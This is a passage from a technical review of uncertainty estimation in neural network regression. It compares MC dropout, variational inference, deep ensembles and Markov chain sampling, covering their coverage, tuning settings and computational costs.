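where each aᵢ(x) is linear in x, apart from a constant. Only the output weights are random, and they are independent, so

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared term is zero on one side and curves upward on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. If the weights were correlated, the sum would include covariance terms, which can be negative, so the variance could have a peak in the middle. Both theorems hold for every distribution in the family, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't help.

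Foong and colleagues also checked how the exact posterior behaves, using networks with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the network gave nearly the same predictions, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Variational inference and MC dropout, however, were as confident between the clusters as near the data.

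With two or more hidden layers, the limit disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that both families can then approximate any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, training did not find such solutions. The standard deviations were often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started from weights that gave a wide band between the clusters, further training removed it.

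The doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable result for networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained by variational inference with independent weights. Their uncertainty was clearly higher between clusters, though lower than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiment was meant to show that such uncertainty is possible, and the balance between prior and data was chosen from a wide range of settings. Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance and measured the distance from the exact answer. I think both results can be right, since deep networks can represent the uncertainty even if ordinary training often doesn't produce it.

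Misplaced uncertainty leads to poor choices when people use it to decide what to measure next. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from a table of 11,934 measurements of ship propulsion, then repeated 50 times the step of adding the point with the largest predictive variance. With the infinitely wide network and exact inference, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for randomly chosen points. With variational inference in one-hidden-layer networks it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points, and with MC dropout it was 0.69, compared with 0.22. Always predicting the average would give about 1. The variational networks never picked a point from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data.

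### Deep ensembles

Because the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, their spread reflects only the random initial weights and data order. A different sample of 1,030 concrete mixes would have led to a different average prediction, but the spread does not include this source of error. Sluijterman and colleagues write the prediction of member m as

μₘ(x) = f(x) + ε_data + ε_train,m

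The error ε_data comes from the particular noisy targets in the training table. It has no index m because all members share it. The error ε_train,m comes from the randomness of training and is different for each member. If the two are independent with mean zero, the variance of the average of M members is

Var(μ̄) = σ²_data + σ²_train / M

The model variance of the ensemble estimates σ²_train, so the spread of the predictions measures the error that averaging mostly removes, not the error that remains.

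An obvious remedy is the ordinary bootstrap, which trains each member on a resampled table. But a resampled table contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, and in the tests of Sluijterman and colleagues the prediction errors were often around 20% larger. Their alternative, bootstrapped deep ensembles, leaves the original predictions alone:

1. Train each member as usual, and save a copy of it 70% of the way through.
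2. For every training input, draw a new target from the Gaussian that the finished member forecasts there.
3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the new targets.
4. Average the squared differences between the retrained and original predictions. This is the estimate of σ²_data.

Training again from scratch would mix in the randomness of training. Starting from the saved copy makes it likely that the network ends up near the same solution, so the difference comes mainly from the targets. The confidence interval is then

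μ̄ ± t √(σ̂²_data + σ̂²_train / M)

where t comes from a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Sluijterman and colleagues prove that its coverage is at least the nominal level if the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and the retrained networks vary as assumed.

They compared their two variance estimates with a reference, the variance of 50 networks that each trained on freshly simulated targets:

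| Simulated dataset | Training randomness | Data randomness | Sum | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.52 | 0.91 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Concrete | 6.45 | 6.02 | 12.47 | 13.03 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |

The sum is within 5% of the reference on the first three datasets and 22% too high on the fourth.

For the concrete data, the average of five networks has an error variance of 6.02 + 6.45/5 = 7.31, or a standard deviation of 2.7 MPa. The variance among the five networks' predictions, computed by dividing by M = 5, averages 0.8 × 6.45 = 5.16, or a standard deviation of 2.3 MPa. The spread of the ordinary ensemble is therefore close to the error of its average here, but only because the two kinds of randomness happen to be about equally large.

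Testing coverage of f(x) requires knowing f, so Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to eight public datasets and treated the forests as the true function and the true noise. They simulated 100 new datasets from each and counted, for each test input, how often an 80% confidence interval contained f(x). Bootstrapped ensembles came closer to 80% coverage than ordinary ones on seven of the eight datasets. On the concrete simulation, bootstrapping reduced the typical gap between actual and nominal coverage from 29 to 16 percentage points and increased the average interval width from 6.4 to 8.7 MPa. It also improved prediction intervals on six of the eight datasets, but by less, because noise makes up most of their width.

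Some of this improvement depends on the choice of true function. A shallow random forest is a step-shaped function that a neural network has trouble fitting. When the true function was a neural network instead, the improvement for 90% confidence intervals on the concrete data shrank from about 9 percentage points to 3. The intervals also depend on how much of the training is repeated. On the Boston data, repeating 40% of the training instead of 10% widened the 80% confidence intervals from 2.84 to 3.7.

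In a separate test on a large dataset of protein measurements, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same targets and another 50 on different ones. Randomness in the data accounted for most of the variance in the predictions when there were fewer than 5,000 training points, and still accounted for a substantial part of it when there were many more.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reached the opposite conclusion for classification. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the right network weights. They randomly reweighted the training examples, trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted dataset, and separated the effect of the reweighting (the data part) from the effect of the random start (the training part). The data part was on average 11% as large as the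 training part for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 30% for ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), 37% for 120,000 news articles, and 66% for 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble's estimate was about 90% as large as the training part.

Sluijterman and colleagues predicted numbers with small networks and redrew the noise in the targets, while Jain and Bates predicted classes, mostly with large networks, and reweighted existing examples. Labels for photographs of cats and trucks contain little noise, so redrawn labels would probably differ less from the originals than redrawn concrete strengths would. The amount of data may also matter. The data part was largest for the smallest dataset, which fits the protein result, though even there it was smaller than the training part. For a table like the concrete one, with about a thousand rows and noisy numerical targets, the regression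 study is the better guide.

An ensemble's interval for f(x) can be too wide even if training randomness dominates, because the spread describes how far a single member might be off, and the average of the members is usually closer to f(x). Suppose the data variance is 11% of the training variance and the ensemble has 25 members. The error variance of the average is then 0.11 + 1/25 = 0.15 times the training variance, so the spread overstates the average's typical error by a factor of about 2.6. This is only a rough illustration, because mutual information is not a variance.

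### Error that all the networks share

The equation for μₘ(x) assumes that the errors average out to zero over datasets and training runs, but often they don't. Heskes conceded one such bias, in which all the networks smooth over a sharp peak. They then err in the same direction, and their spread can be tiny.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested a deep ensemble on an artificial problem with one input. Where the input is below 0.4, the true function oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise. Above 0.4, the function is smooth and the data are noisy. Regularisation, which favours simple functions, kept the ensemble members from following the oscillations. Their predictions were similar there, so the model variance was low where the average was most wrong.

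The estimated noise variance, on the other hand, was far too high in that region. The second output of each network learns the average squared error, which is

average of (y − μ(x))² = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

where σ²(x) is the true noise variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 MPa, and all the networks predict 3 MPa too little for some recipe. The estimated noise variance becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and the prediction interval is about ±6.2 MPa, which contains nearly every block. If the networks' means have a standard deviation of 0.2 MPa, the range for f(x) is only ±0.4 MPa and practically never contains the true average. The engineer would conclude that the recipe is unpredictable and that more data or a better network would be no use, and both conclusions would be false.

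This compensation works only where the error appears in the training data. A gap between clusters contains no training points, so an error that the networks share there does not increase the estimated noise.

Sluijterman and colleagues found large shared errors at some inputs of their Boston simulation, where their own intervals also had poor coverage. They report that such errors did more harm than noise with the wrong shape. Partial retraining can't detect these errors because it simulates targets from the networks' own predictions, which contain the same errors. Adding members to the ensemble doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of the spread more stable.

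Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the estimated epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Assessing bias separately seems right, but treating the estimate as a lower bound is unsafe for MC dropout, whose spread can be larger than the error. In the example with a million points, the spread is 3.3 and the prediction is off by about 1.1. To find an error that the networks share, an engineer needs measurements they did not train on, such as several blocks of one recipe whose average strength is far from the prediction.

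## Which settings must be tuned, and what do they do to the intervals?

The width of an interval depends partly on numbers that someone chooses before training, such as the dropout rate, so two engineers who use the same method on the same concrete table can get very different intervals. People usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled points the network did not train on.

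### MC dropout

Gal and Ghahramani assume the same noise variance for all inputs, which they write as 1/τ. The number τ is the noise precision, and Gal and Ghahramani tie it to the other settings:

τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the dropout rate (Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of keeping a unit), N is the number of training points, λ is the weight decay (how strongly training penalises large weights), and l is the prior length-scale. Gal and Ghahramani explain in their appendix that the first-layer weights have a prior standard deviation of 1/l, so a short length-scale allows functions that change quickly.

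If we train on 927 concrete mixes (90% of the table) with p = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, the noise variance is 0.195/l². The noise standard deviation is then 0.44 MPa for l = 1, 4.4 MPa for l = 0.1 and 44 MPa for l = 0.01. Training doesn't use l, so all three cases give the same network and the same predictions. But the noise alone makes the 95% interval ±0.9, ±8.7 or ±87 MPa, respectively.

Gal and Ghahramani set l to 0.01 for most of their datasets, ran an automated search for the τ with the best validation log-likelihood, and then computed the weight decay λ from the formula. Raising λ shrinks the weights, which narrows the spread of the passes, but for a fixed l it also increases the assumed noise variance. Doubling the amount of data N without halving λ also doubles the assumed noise variance.

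A higher dropout rate widens the spread. For fixed weights, the standard deviation of the passes is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), as in the single-weight example earlier. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, varied the rate in a network that imitates a physics simulator. The network takes in maps of heat sources and materials and predicts the temperature at each point of a grid. The target coverage was 90%:

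| Dropout rate | Accuracy | Coverage | Standard deviation of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 18.3% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 96.6% | 24.5% | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 95.9% | 31.2% | 0.019 |
| 0.20 | 94.1% | 42.8% | 0.031 |

The standard deviation grew by a factor of 5.2 between the lowest and highest rates, close to the 5.0 that the formula gives for fixed weights. Accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.05, and higher rates widened the intervals but made the predictions less accurate. Even at a rate of 0.20, the intervals would have to be about three times as wide to reach 90% coverage, assuming Gaussian errors.

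Chin's intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the mean of 50 passes. This width would nominally give 95% coverage, so the 90% target was lenient. The intervals include no noise term, which is reasonable here because the training temperatures come from a deterministic solver. The missing coverage therefore reflects network errors that the dropout spread did not capture. Chin reports 77.2% coverage for MC dropout at a rate of 0.05 in the main comparison but 24.5% in this table, and does not explain the difference. I would trust the direction of the changes in the table but not the exact coverage.

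The dropout rate may matter less in other networks. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with tanh units on measurements of atmospheric CO₂, at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two rates gave almost the same uncertainty.

### Learning the dropout rate

Trying out rates by hand becomes impractical when every layer has its own, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let training choose the rates instead. (The name comes from the Concrete distribution, a continuous version of a discrete one, and has nothing to do with the building material.) They minimise the average negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for each layer, which is proportional to

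(1/N) [ l²(1 − p)‖M‖²/2 − K H(p) ]

where M holds the layer's weights, K is the number of units that dropout can switch off, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate toward 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. As N grows, the penalty weakens and the likelihood pushes the rate toward zero. Training by gradients needs a smooth function of p, so Gal and colleagues replace each on-off switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls near one of the two ends.

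They tested learned dropout rates on data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 training points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, the model variance had fallen and the estimated noise was approaching its true value. On public regression datasets, the method matched hand-tuned dropout. In *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021), the learned rates did not depend on their starting values.

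This answers part of the objection that the dropout spread ignores the amount of data. But somebody still has to choose l, and the loss does not reward correct coverage. A learned dropout rate also can't fix the shape of the uncertainty. The theorem of Foong and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer holds for any dropout rate, so the variance in those networks still can't peak between two clusters of data. Djupskås and colleagues also tuned their settings and used the known noise level in the loss, but the dropout variance did not resemble the noise.

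### Prior and network size in variational inference

In variational inference, the main setting is the prior standard deviation of the weights, and there is rarely any knowledge to base it on. *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, uses 5 for all weights and 10 for all biases (the constants added to each unit's input), mainly to discourage the values from diverging.

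A larger prior standard deviation widens the interval, sometimes even where data are plentiful. In the earlier example with two correlated weights, the approximate variance was somewhat too large at a familiar input. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that in linear regression the approximate variance of f, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one when all weights have the same prior variance and the approximation treats them as independent.

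The excess can be huge when there are many weights. Suppose all inputs lie along one direction, in which all P weights contribute equally, and the data supply a precision (one over the variance) of 99 in that direction. With prior standard deviation s, the variances of f at a familiar input of length 1 are

exact: 1 / (99 + 1/s²)

approximate: 1 / (99/P + 1/s²)

The prior hardly affects the exact interval, but it practically determines the approximate one when there are many weights. The exact standard deviation is 0.10 with both s = 1 and s = 5. With s = 1, the approximation gives 0.14 for two weights and 0.95 for 1,024 weights, which is almost the prior's own value. With s = 5 and 1,024 weights, it gives 2.7.

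Odgers and colleagues also trained two neural networks on a sine wave, with 16 and 512 units per layer. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger one had much wider credible intervals. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Posterior temperature

Temperature is a number T that sharpens or flattens the whole posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and concentrates on the best-fitting weights. If the posterior is Gaussian and the network is linear in its weights, T multiplies the model variance. Lowering T does not change the noise variance, so it often has little effect on a prediction interval. In the five-network concrete example, with a model variance of 0.212 and a noise variance of 1.0, T = 0.1 would narrow the prediction interval only from ±2.16 to ±1.98 MPa, while the range for f(x) would shrink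 by about two thirds.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that the ordinary posterior of deep networks (temperature T = 1) predicted poorly and that cooling it (T < 1) improved the predictions significantly. This was surprising because T = 1 should be best if the model and the prior are right. The finding mainly concerns classification, but *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the effect also occurs in regression.

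Researchers have since offered several explanations:

- Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior more faithfully and found no need for cooling. They attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Other researchers still found it after treating augmentation in a principled way.
- The prior or the noise model may be wrong. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that this causes the effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely.
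- The approximation may be at fault. Odgers and colleagues show that cooling can help even when the model and the prior are exactly right, because it corrects the inflated variance described above.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that the cold posterior effect was still not completely explained. The proposed explanations are compatible, and the third has gained support. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximation methods, four types of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The type of prior made little difference. Lowering the temperature helped variational inference a lot and ensemble-based methods much less. They advise choosing the approximation method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data.

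A temperature tuned this way suits the data used to tune it. In regression tests by Odgers and colleagues, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 on familiar data and higher, often above 1, on unfamiliar data.

### Ensembles

Deep ensembles need no explicit prior, but weight decay and the length of training have a similar influence. Consider linear models trained by gradient descent with step size η from different starting weights. After t steps, the difference between two members in a given direction of weight space has shrunk by the factor

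(1 − η(h + λ))^t

where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction, which is zero if the data contain no information about it. Take η = 0.1. Where h = 1, the difference practically vanishes within 100 steps. Where h = 0, it lasts forever without weight decay, but with λ = 0.01 it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to almost nothing after 10,000. Weight decay therefore removes the disagreement exactly where data are missing and the interval should be wide. Stopping early preserves more of it. Neural networks have many solutions, so their members usually keep some disagreement, but the same forces act on them.

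The learned noise variance depends on these settings too. A larger network, or one that trains for longer, can fit the noise in the training points. Its errors on those points then shrink, and so does the estimated noise variance, which makes the interval too narrow. Early stopping and weight decay counteract this. If they are too strong, the network misses real patterns and its noise estimate includes them, as happened with the ensemble of Jiménez and colleagues, and the interval becomes too wide.

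### What the tuning criteria reward

The simplest criterion is the root-mean-square error, √(average of (y − μ̄)²). It does not depend on interval width, so intervals of ±1 and ±100 MPa around the same predictions get the same score. Kompa and colleagues used this criterion to choose settings for all their methods, to imitate ordinary practice. Their dropout and ensemble intervals were too narrow, although these also seem to have lacked a noise term. In Chin's table, choosing by accuracy would lead to a rate of 0.05, which gives 24.5% coverage.

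The log-likelihood does include the width. For a Gaussian forecast with total variance V, the score is the average over the validation points of

−½ log(2πV) − (y − μ̄)² / (2V)

and higher is better. The first term penalises wide forecasts and the second penalises errors that are large for the claimed variance.

The Winkler score judges the interval itself. For an interval from L to U with nominal level 1 − α, it is the average of

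(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. At 95%, each MPa outside costs 40. Moving both limits outward by a small δ adds 2δ to every point's score and saves 40δ on each miss, so widening pays off as long as more than 5% of the points are outside.

Consider three networks whose errors are Gaussian with mean zero (errors and standard deviations in MPa):

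| Network | Typical error | Claimed standard deviation | Coverage of 95% interval | Log-likelihood | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 76% | −3.41 | 35.3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 88% | −3.09 | 25.7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 95% | −3.36 | 32.7 |

Squared error doesn't distinguish A from B. The log-likelihood ranks C above A because C's large variance makes up for its worse predictions. Both the log-likelihood and the Winkler score rank B first because its predictions are more accurate than C's, even though its intervals miss 12% of the time. If B's predicted standard deviation were 5, its intervals would cover 95%, its log-likelihood would improve to −3.03 and its Winkler score to 23.4. When the predictions are fixed, both scores are therefore best at the right width. They can mislead when a setting changes the predictions as well as the width, as most settings do.

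This makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point out that MC dropout beat two other methods on log-likelihood in Gal and Ghahramani's tests, but also had lower squared error on nine of the ten datasets. The better likelihood may have come from more accurate point predictions alone.

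Tuning for log-likelihood can also improve the prediction interval by making the interval for f worse. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 points around a line of slope 1, with noise that varied with x, and fitted a model that assumed the noise was constant and smaller than it was. Inflating the posterior variance improved the test log-likelihood because the extra variance made up for the noise the model left out. The exact 95% credible interval for the slope ran from 0.63 to 1.07, while the one with the best test log-likelihood ran from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero and so doesn't show that y rises with x.

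Using the log-likelihood as the training loss causes another problem. Its gradient with respect to the predicted mean is (μ − y)/σ². If the network misses two points by 3 MPa and predicts a standard deviation of 1 MPa for one and 10 MPa for the other, the second point's gradient is a hundredth the size of the first's. A network can thus predict a large standard deviation in a difficult region and then almost stop learning it. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, multiply each point's loss by its estimated variance raised to a power β. They report better squared error and log-likelihood, and less sensitivity to other settings, but β is one more setting to choose.

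### Why a tuned width is not a guarantee

One could skip these scores and adjust the noise variance of MC dropout until 95% of the validation points are inside their intervals. Sluijterman and colleagues note that this is often possible, and that the test score will also look good if the test data resemble the validation data. A good score does not show that either the noise variance or the model variance is right. In one of their examples, the true noise varied with x but the estimate was constant. The 68% intervals contained 65% of the points, even though they were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

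Tuning also favours settings that happened to do well on the validation data. Suppose an engineer tries ten settings, all with a true coverage of 92%, on 100 validation points. Each has an 18% chance of covering at least 95 of them. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one setting would do so would be 86%. Because the settings are tested on the same points, the real chance is lower, but still more than 18%.

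A coverage guarantee has to follow from stated assumptions and a procedure fixed before anyone sees the outcome. It is possible for new mixes from the same source if the engineer freezes the network and all its settings, then uses fresh points only to rescale the finished intervals by a rule chosen in advance. The searches above usually reuse one validation set for several choices, such as the dropout rate, the weight decay and when to stop training. They reach 95% coverage on those validation points, but the engineer still has to measure coverage on new ones.

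## How many sampled networks are needed, and what do they cost?

The number of sampled networks can be set without validation data, because more samples are generally better and the limit is compute. If noise makes up most of the variance, five sampled networks give nearly the same prediction interval as fifty. An interval for f(x) needs about 30, or a correction that widens it with fewer. Beyond that, extra samples only bring the interval closer to what the method would give with unlimited samples, which can still be wrong.

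### Training once, predicting many times

Training happens once, while the cost of prediction recurs with every new input. This table counts both in units of one ordinary network, for M ensemble members or T random passes:

| Method | Training | Weights to store | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 run | 1 set | T, often 50 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 1 run with twice the parameters | 2 sets | T |
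| Deep ensemble | M runs, often 5 or 10 | M sets | M |
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble | 1.3 × M runs | 2 × M sets | 2 × M |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 1 chain per starting point, often after a training run | 1 set per kept sample | 1 per kept sample, often hundreds |

The bootstrapped ensembles of Sluijterman and colleagues need twice as many passes as ordinary ones because every member has a retrained copy.

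Chin reports times for the heat simulator discussed earlier, which has 33.7 million weights. On one V100 graphics processor (GPU), a single pass took 2.1 milliseconds, five ensemble members took 10.5 and 50 dropout passes took 105. At four bytes per weight, the dropout network occupies about 135 MB and the ensemble about 674 MB. Dropout therefore takes less computation to train and less memory to store than the ensemble, but ten times as long to make a prediction.

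These times are exact multiples of 2.1 because they assume the passes run one after another. A GPU can also process 50 copies of an input together, each with its own dropout mask, if it has enough memory for the intermediate results. Ensemble members can train and run on separate GPUs, so ten GPUs can train ten members in the time one GPU takes to train one. The total computation stays the same.

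Some Bayesian methods evaluate several sampled networks at every training step. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir and Streit (2026) put these networks on different GPUs. The usual approach, splitting the data between GPUs, gave a better raw speedup for a fixed workload. But splitting the networks let each GPU randomly alter the same training examples differently, and training needed fewer passes through the data.

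### What a small number of samples does

Suppose the sampler is perfect, in the sense that f(x) behaves like one more draw from the Gaussian that produced the M predictions. The range μ̄ ± 1.96 s still contains f(x) less than 95% of the time, where

s² = Σ (μₘ − μ̄)² / (M − 1)

There are two reasons. If the Gaussian has variance V, the average μ̄ has a variance of V/M, so the difference f(x) − μ̄ has variance V(1 + 1/M) instead of V. Also, s is only an estimate of √V. For Gaussian samples its relative error is about 1/√(2(M − 1)), and when s comes out too small, the range is too short. Dividing by s instead of √V turns the Gaussian into a t distribution:

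(f(x) − μ̄) / (s √(1 + 1/M)) follows a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom

The coverage is therefore the probability that such a t variable lies within 1.96/√(1 + 1/M) of zero. To get exactly 95%, replace 1.96 with the 97.5% point of the t distribution times √(1 + 1/M):

| Samples M | Relative error of s | Coverage of μ̄ ± 1.96 s | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 85% | 3.04 |
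| 10 | 24% | 91% | 2.37 |
| 30 | 13% | 94% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 7% | 95% | 1.99 |

Dividing by M instead of M − 1 when computing the variance lowers the coverage with five samples to about 82%. Sluijterman and colleagues use the t value to build a range from an ordinary ensemble, but they divide by M and leave out √(1 + 1/M), so their range would cover about 91% here.

In the example of five networks that predict about 10.1 MPa, s is 0.51 MPa. The corrected range for f(x) is 8.5 to 11.7 MPa, and the uncorrected range is 9.1 to 11.1 MPa.

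The prediction interval for the next block changes much less. Its noise variance was 1.0 and its model variance about 0.27 (dividing by M − 1), so a 35% error in s changes the width by only 6 to 8%. With five networks, the nominal 95% interval contains the next block about 94% of the time if the noise variance is right and the model variance is typical. But when a network imitates a deterministic simulator, there is no noise variance, so the coverage in the table applies in full.

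The quantiles of a sum of a t variable and Gaussian noise have no simple formula, so Sluijterman and colleagues simulate the sum. They draw a value from the t distribution, scale it by the estimated error of the average, add μ̄ and Gaussian noise, and repeat. The quantiles of the results are the limits of the prediction interval.

Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* aims for an effective sample size of 10% of the total, so 1,000 stored samples would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

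### Why more members don't close the gap

Chin varied the size of a deep ensemble for the heat simulator. The target coverage was 90%, and the intervals were two standard deviations either side of the mean. The last column below applies the t formula above, with 2 in place of 1.96, to show what a perfect sampler would achieve:

| Members | Measured coverage | Coverage with a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|
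| 2 | 52.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 77% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 86% |
| 7 | 72.4% | 89% |

Even a perfect sampler's intervals would often miss with so few members, so the formula predicts some of the improvement from two members to seven. But the measured coverage is 13 to 18 percentage points below the prediction, and the difference does not shrink as the ensemble grows. If Chin's standard deviation divides by M, the last column becomes 55, 71, 82 and 87%, and the difference grows from about 3 points to 14.

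Chin suggests that reliable coverage requires many more members, but the table gives little reason to expect that. More members make s a more stable estimate of the spread due to training randomness, but errors shared by all members remain in the average μ̄ and do not affect s. If coverage levelled off at 75%, for example, the typical error of the average would be about 1.7 times the spread (assuming Gaussian errors), and adding members would not change that ratio.

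The exact figures are doubtful. Chin's main comparison gives 52.4% coverage for five members, against 68.2% in this table, without an explanation.

### Ten training runs or one

Chavare (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared an ensemble of ten networks with MC dropout, using dropout rates learned during training. The networks predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thickness of its two parts. Chavare ran 90 conventional simulations, used 85 for training and five for testing, and tracked the displacement of one point on the beam over 101 time steps.

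| | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| Training time | about 2.6 hours on a T4 GPU | about 10 hours on an A100 GPU |
| Passes per prediction | 50 | 10 |
| Mean error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage of ±2 standard deviations | 100% | 42.2% |
| Mean width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |

The hours are not directly comparable because the A100 is a much faster GPU. Both methods used the same architecture and 200 passes through the data per run, so the ensemble needed roughly ten times as much computation. For comparison, one conventional simulation takes about 15 minutes on a desktop computer, so all 90 took less than 23 hours.

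Nine of the ten members had nearly the same test error, about 2.5%. On two of the test simulations, the members' predictions were so close together that the band was only 2.4 to 3.7 mm wide, but they were all wrong in the same direction, and the band contained the true displacement only 5 or 6% of the time. On the other three, one badly trained member's predictions differed from the rest and widened the band to between 10 and 11 mm, which raised coverage to 65–67%. Ten well-trained members would therefore probably have had worse coverage, and even a hundred would not have revealed the error they shared.

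Chavare calls the dropout bands well calibrated, but nominal 95% bands that contain every test point are probably too wide. The 505 test points come from only five simulations, and neighbouring time steps are closely related, so the test can't distinguish 95% coverage from 99%. The test is strong evidence against the ensemble's bands on this problem but weak evidence that dropout would work on another one.

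### Cheaper Markov chains

Full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can require a great deal of computation. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For an image classifier, each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Including the discarded samples, this took 870 samples and about 61 million passes through the data. They intended the method as a tool for studying the posterior, not for practical use.

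Starting each chain at a trained network avoids the long search for weights that fit the data. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, each chain runs 50,000 steps to warm up and tune the sampler. It then runs 10,000 more and keeps every tenth or hundredth set of weights from those.

The sampler moves at a fixed energy and skips the accept-or-reject step, so it must take short steps to limit the bias. Each step needs two gradients, for a total of 120,000 per chain. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needed about 1.1 million in the same comparison. The number of gradients is fixed in advance, so parallel chains finish together, whereas a NUTS run lasts as long as its slowest chain.

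On the large protein dataset, the ensemble took 12.4 minutes to train. Microcanonical sampling added 19.5 minutes and NUTS added 152.9. Across six datasets, microcanonical sampling added between one and four times the ensemble's training time. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and each gradient used the entire dataset, which becomes impractical for large datasets.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* replaces these full gradients with estimates from small batches. The estimates are noisier in some directions of weight space than in others, and the paper proves that this unevenness pushes the samples away from the posterior. Rescaling each weight by the estimated noise of its gradient reduces the problem. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated gradient noise, rescaling cut the squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, compared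 with 0.0001 for full gradients. For a Gaussian centred on zero, these scores correspond to variances that are wrong by roughly 100%, 33% and 1%. A variance that is wrong by a third makes an interval for f(x) about 15% too wide or 18% too narrow.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, where it once took 10 or 100 times longer. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that, in one benchmark, sampling from ten trained networks added only 25% to the computation. The extra computation then comes mainly at prediction. On a table of airfoil measurements, Sommer and Rügamer found that one chain with 1,000 samples matched the log-likelihood of an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to produce, but each prediction takes 1,000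 passes with the chain and 35 with the ensemble. They estimate that prediction with modern sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work.

Storage also grows with the number of samples. One set of weights for an image network with 11.2 million parameters takes about 45 MB, so 1,000 samples take 45 GB. Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving them all to disk and compressing them later, because the best choice of samples depends on what they will be used for. For example, estimating the probability of an extreme value requires more samples than estimating a mean.

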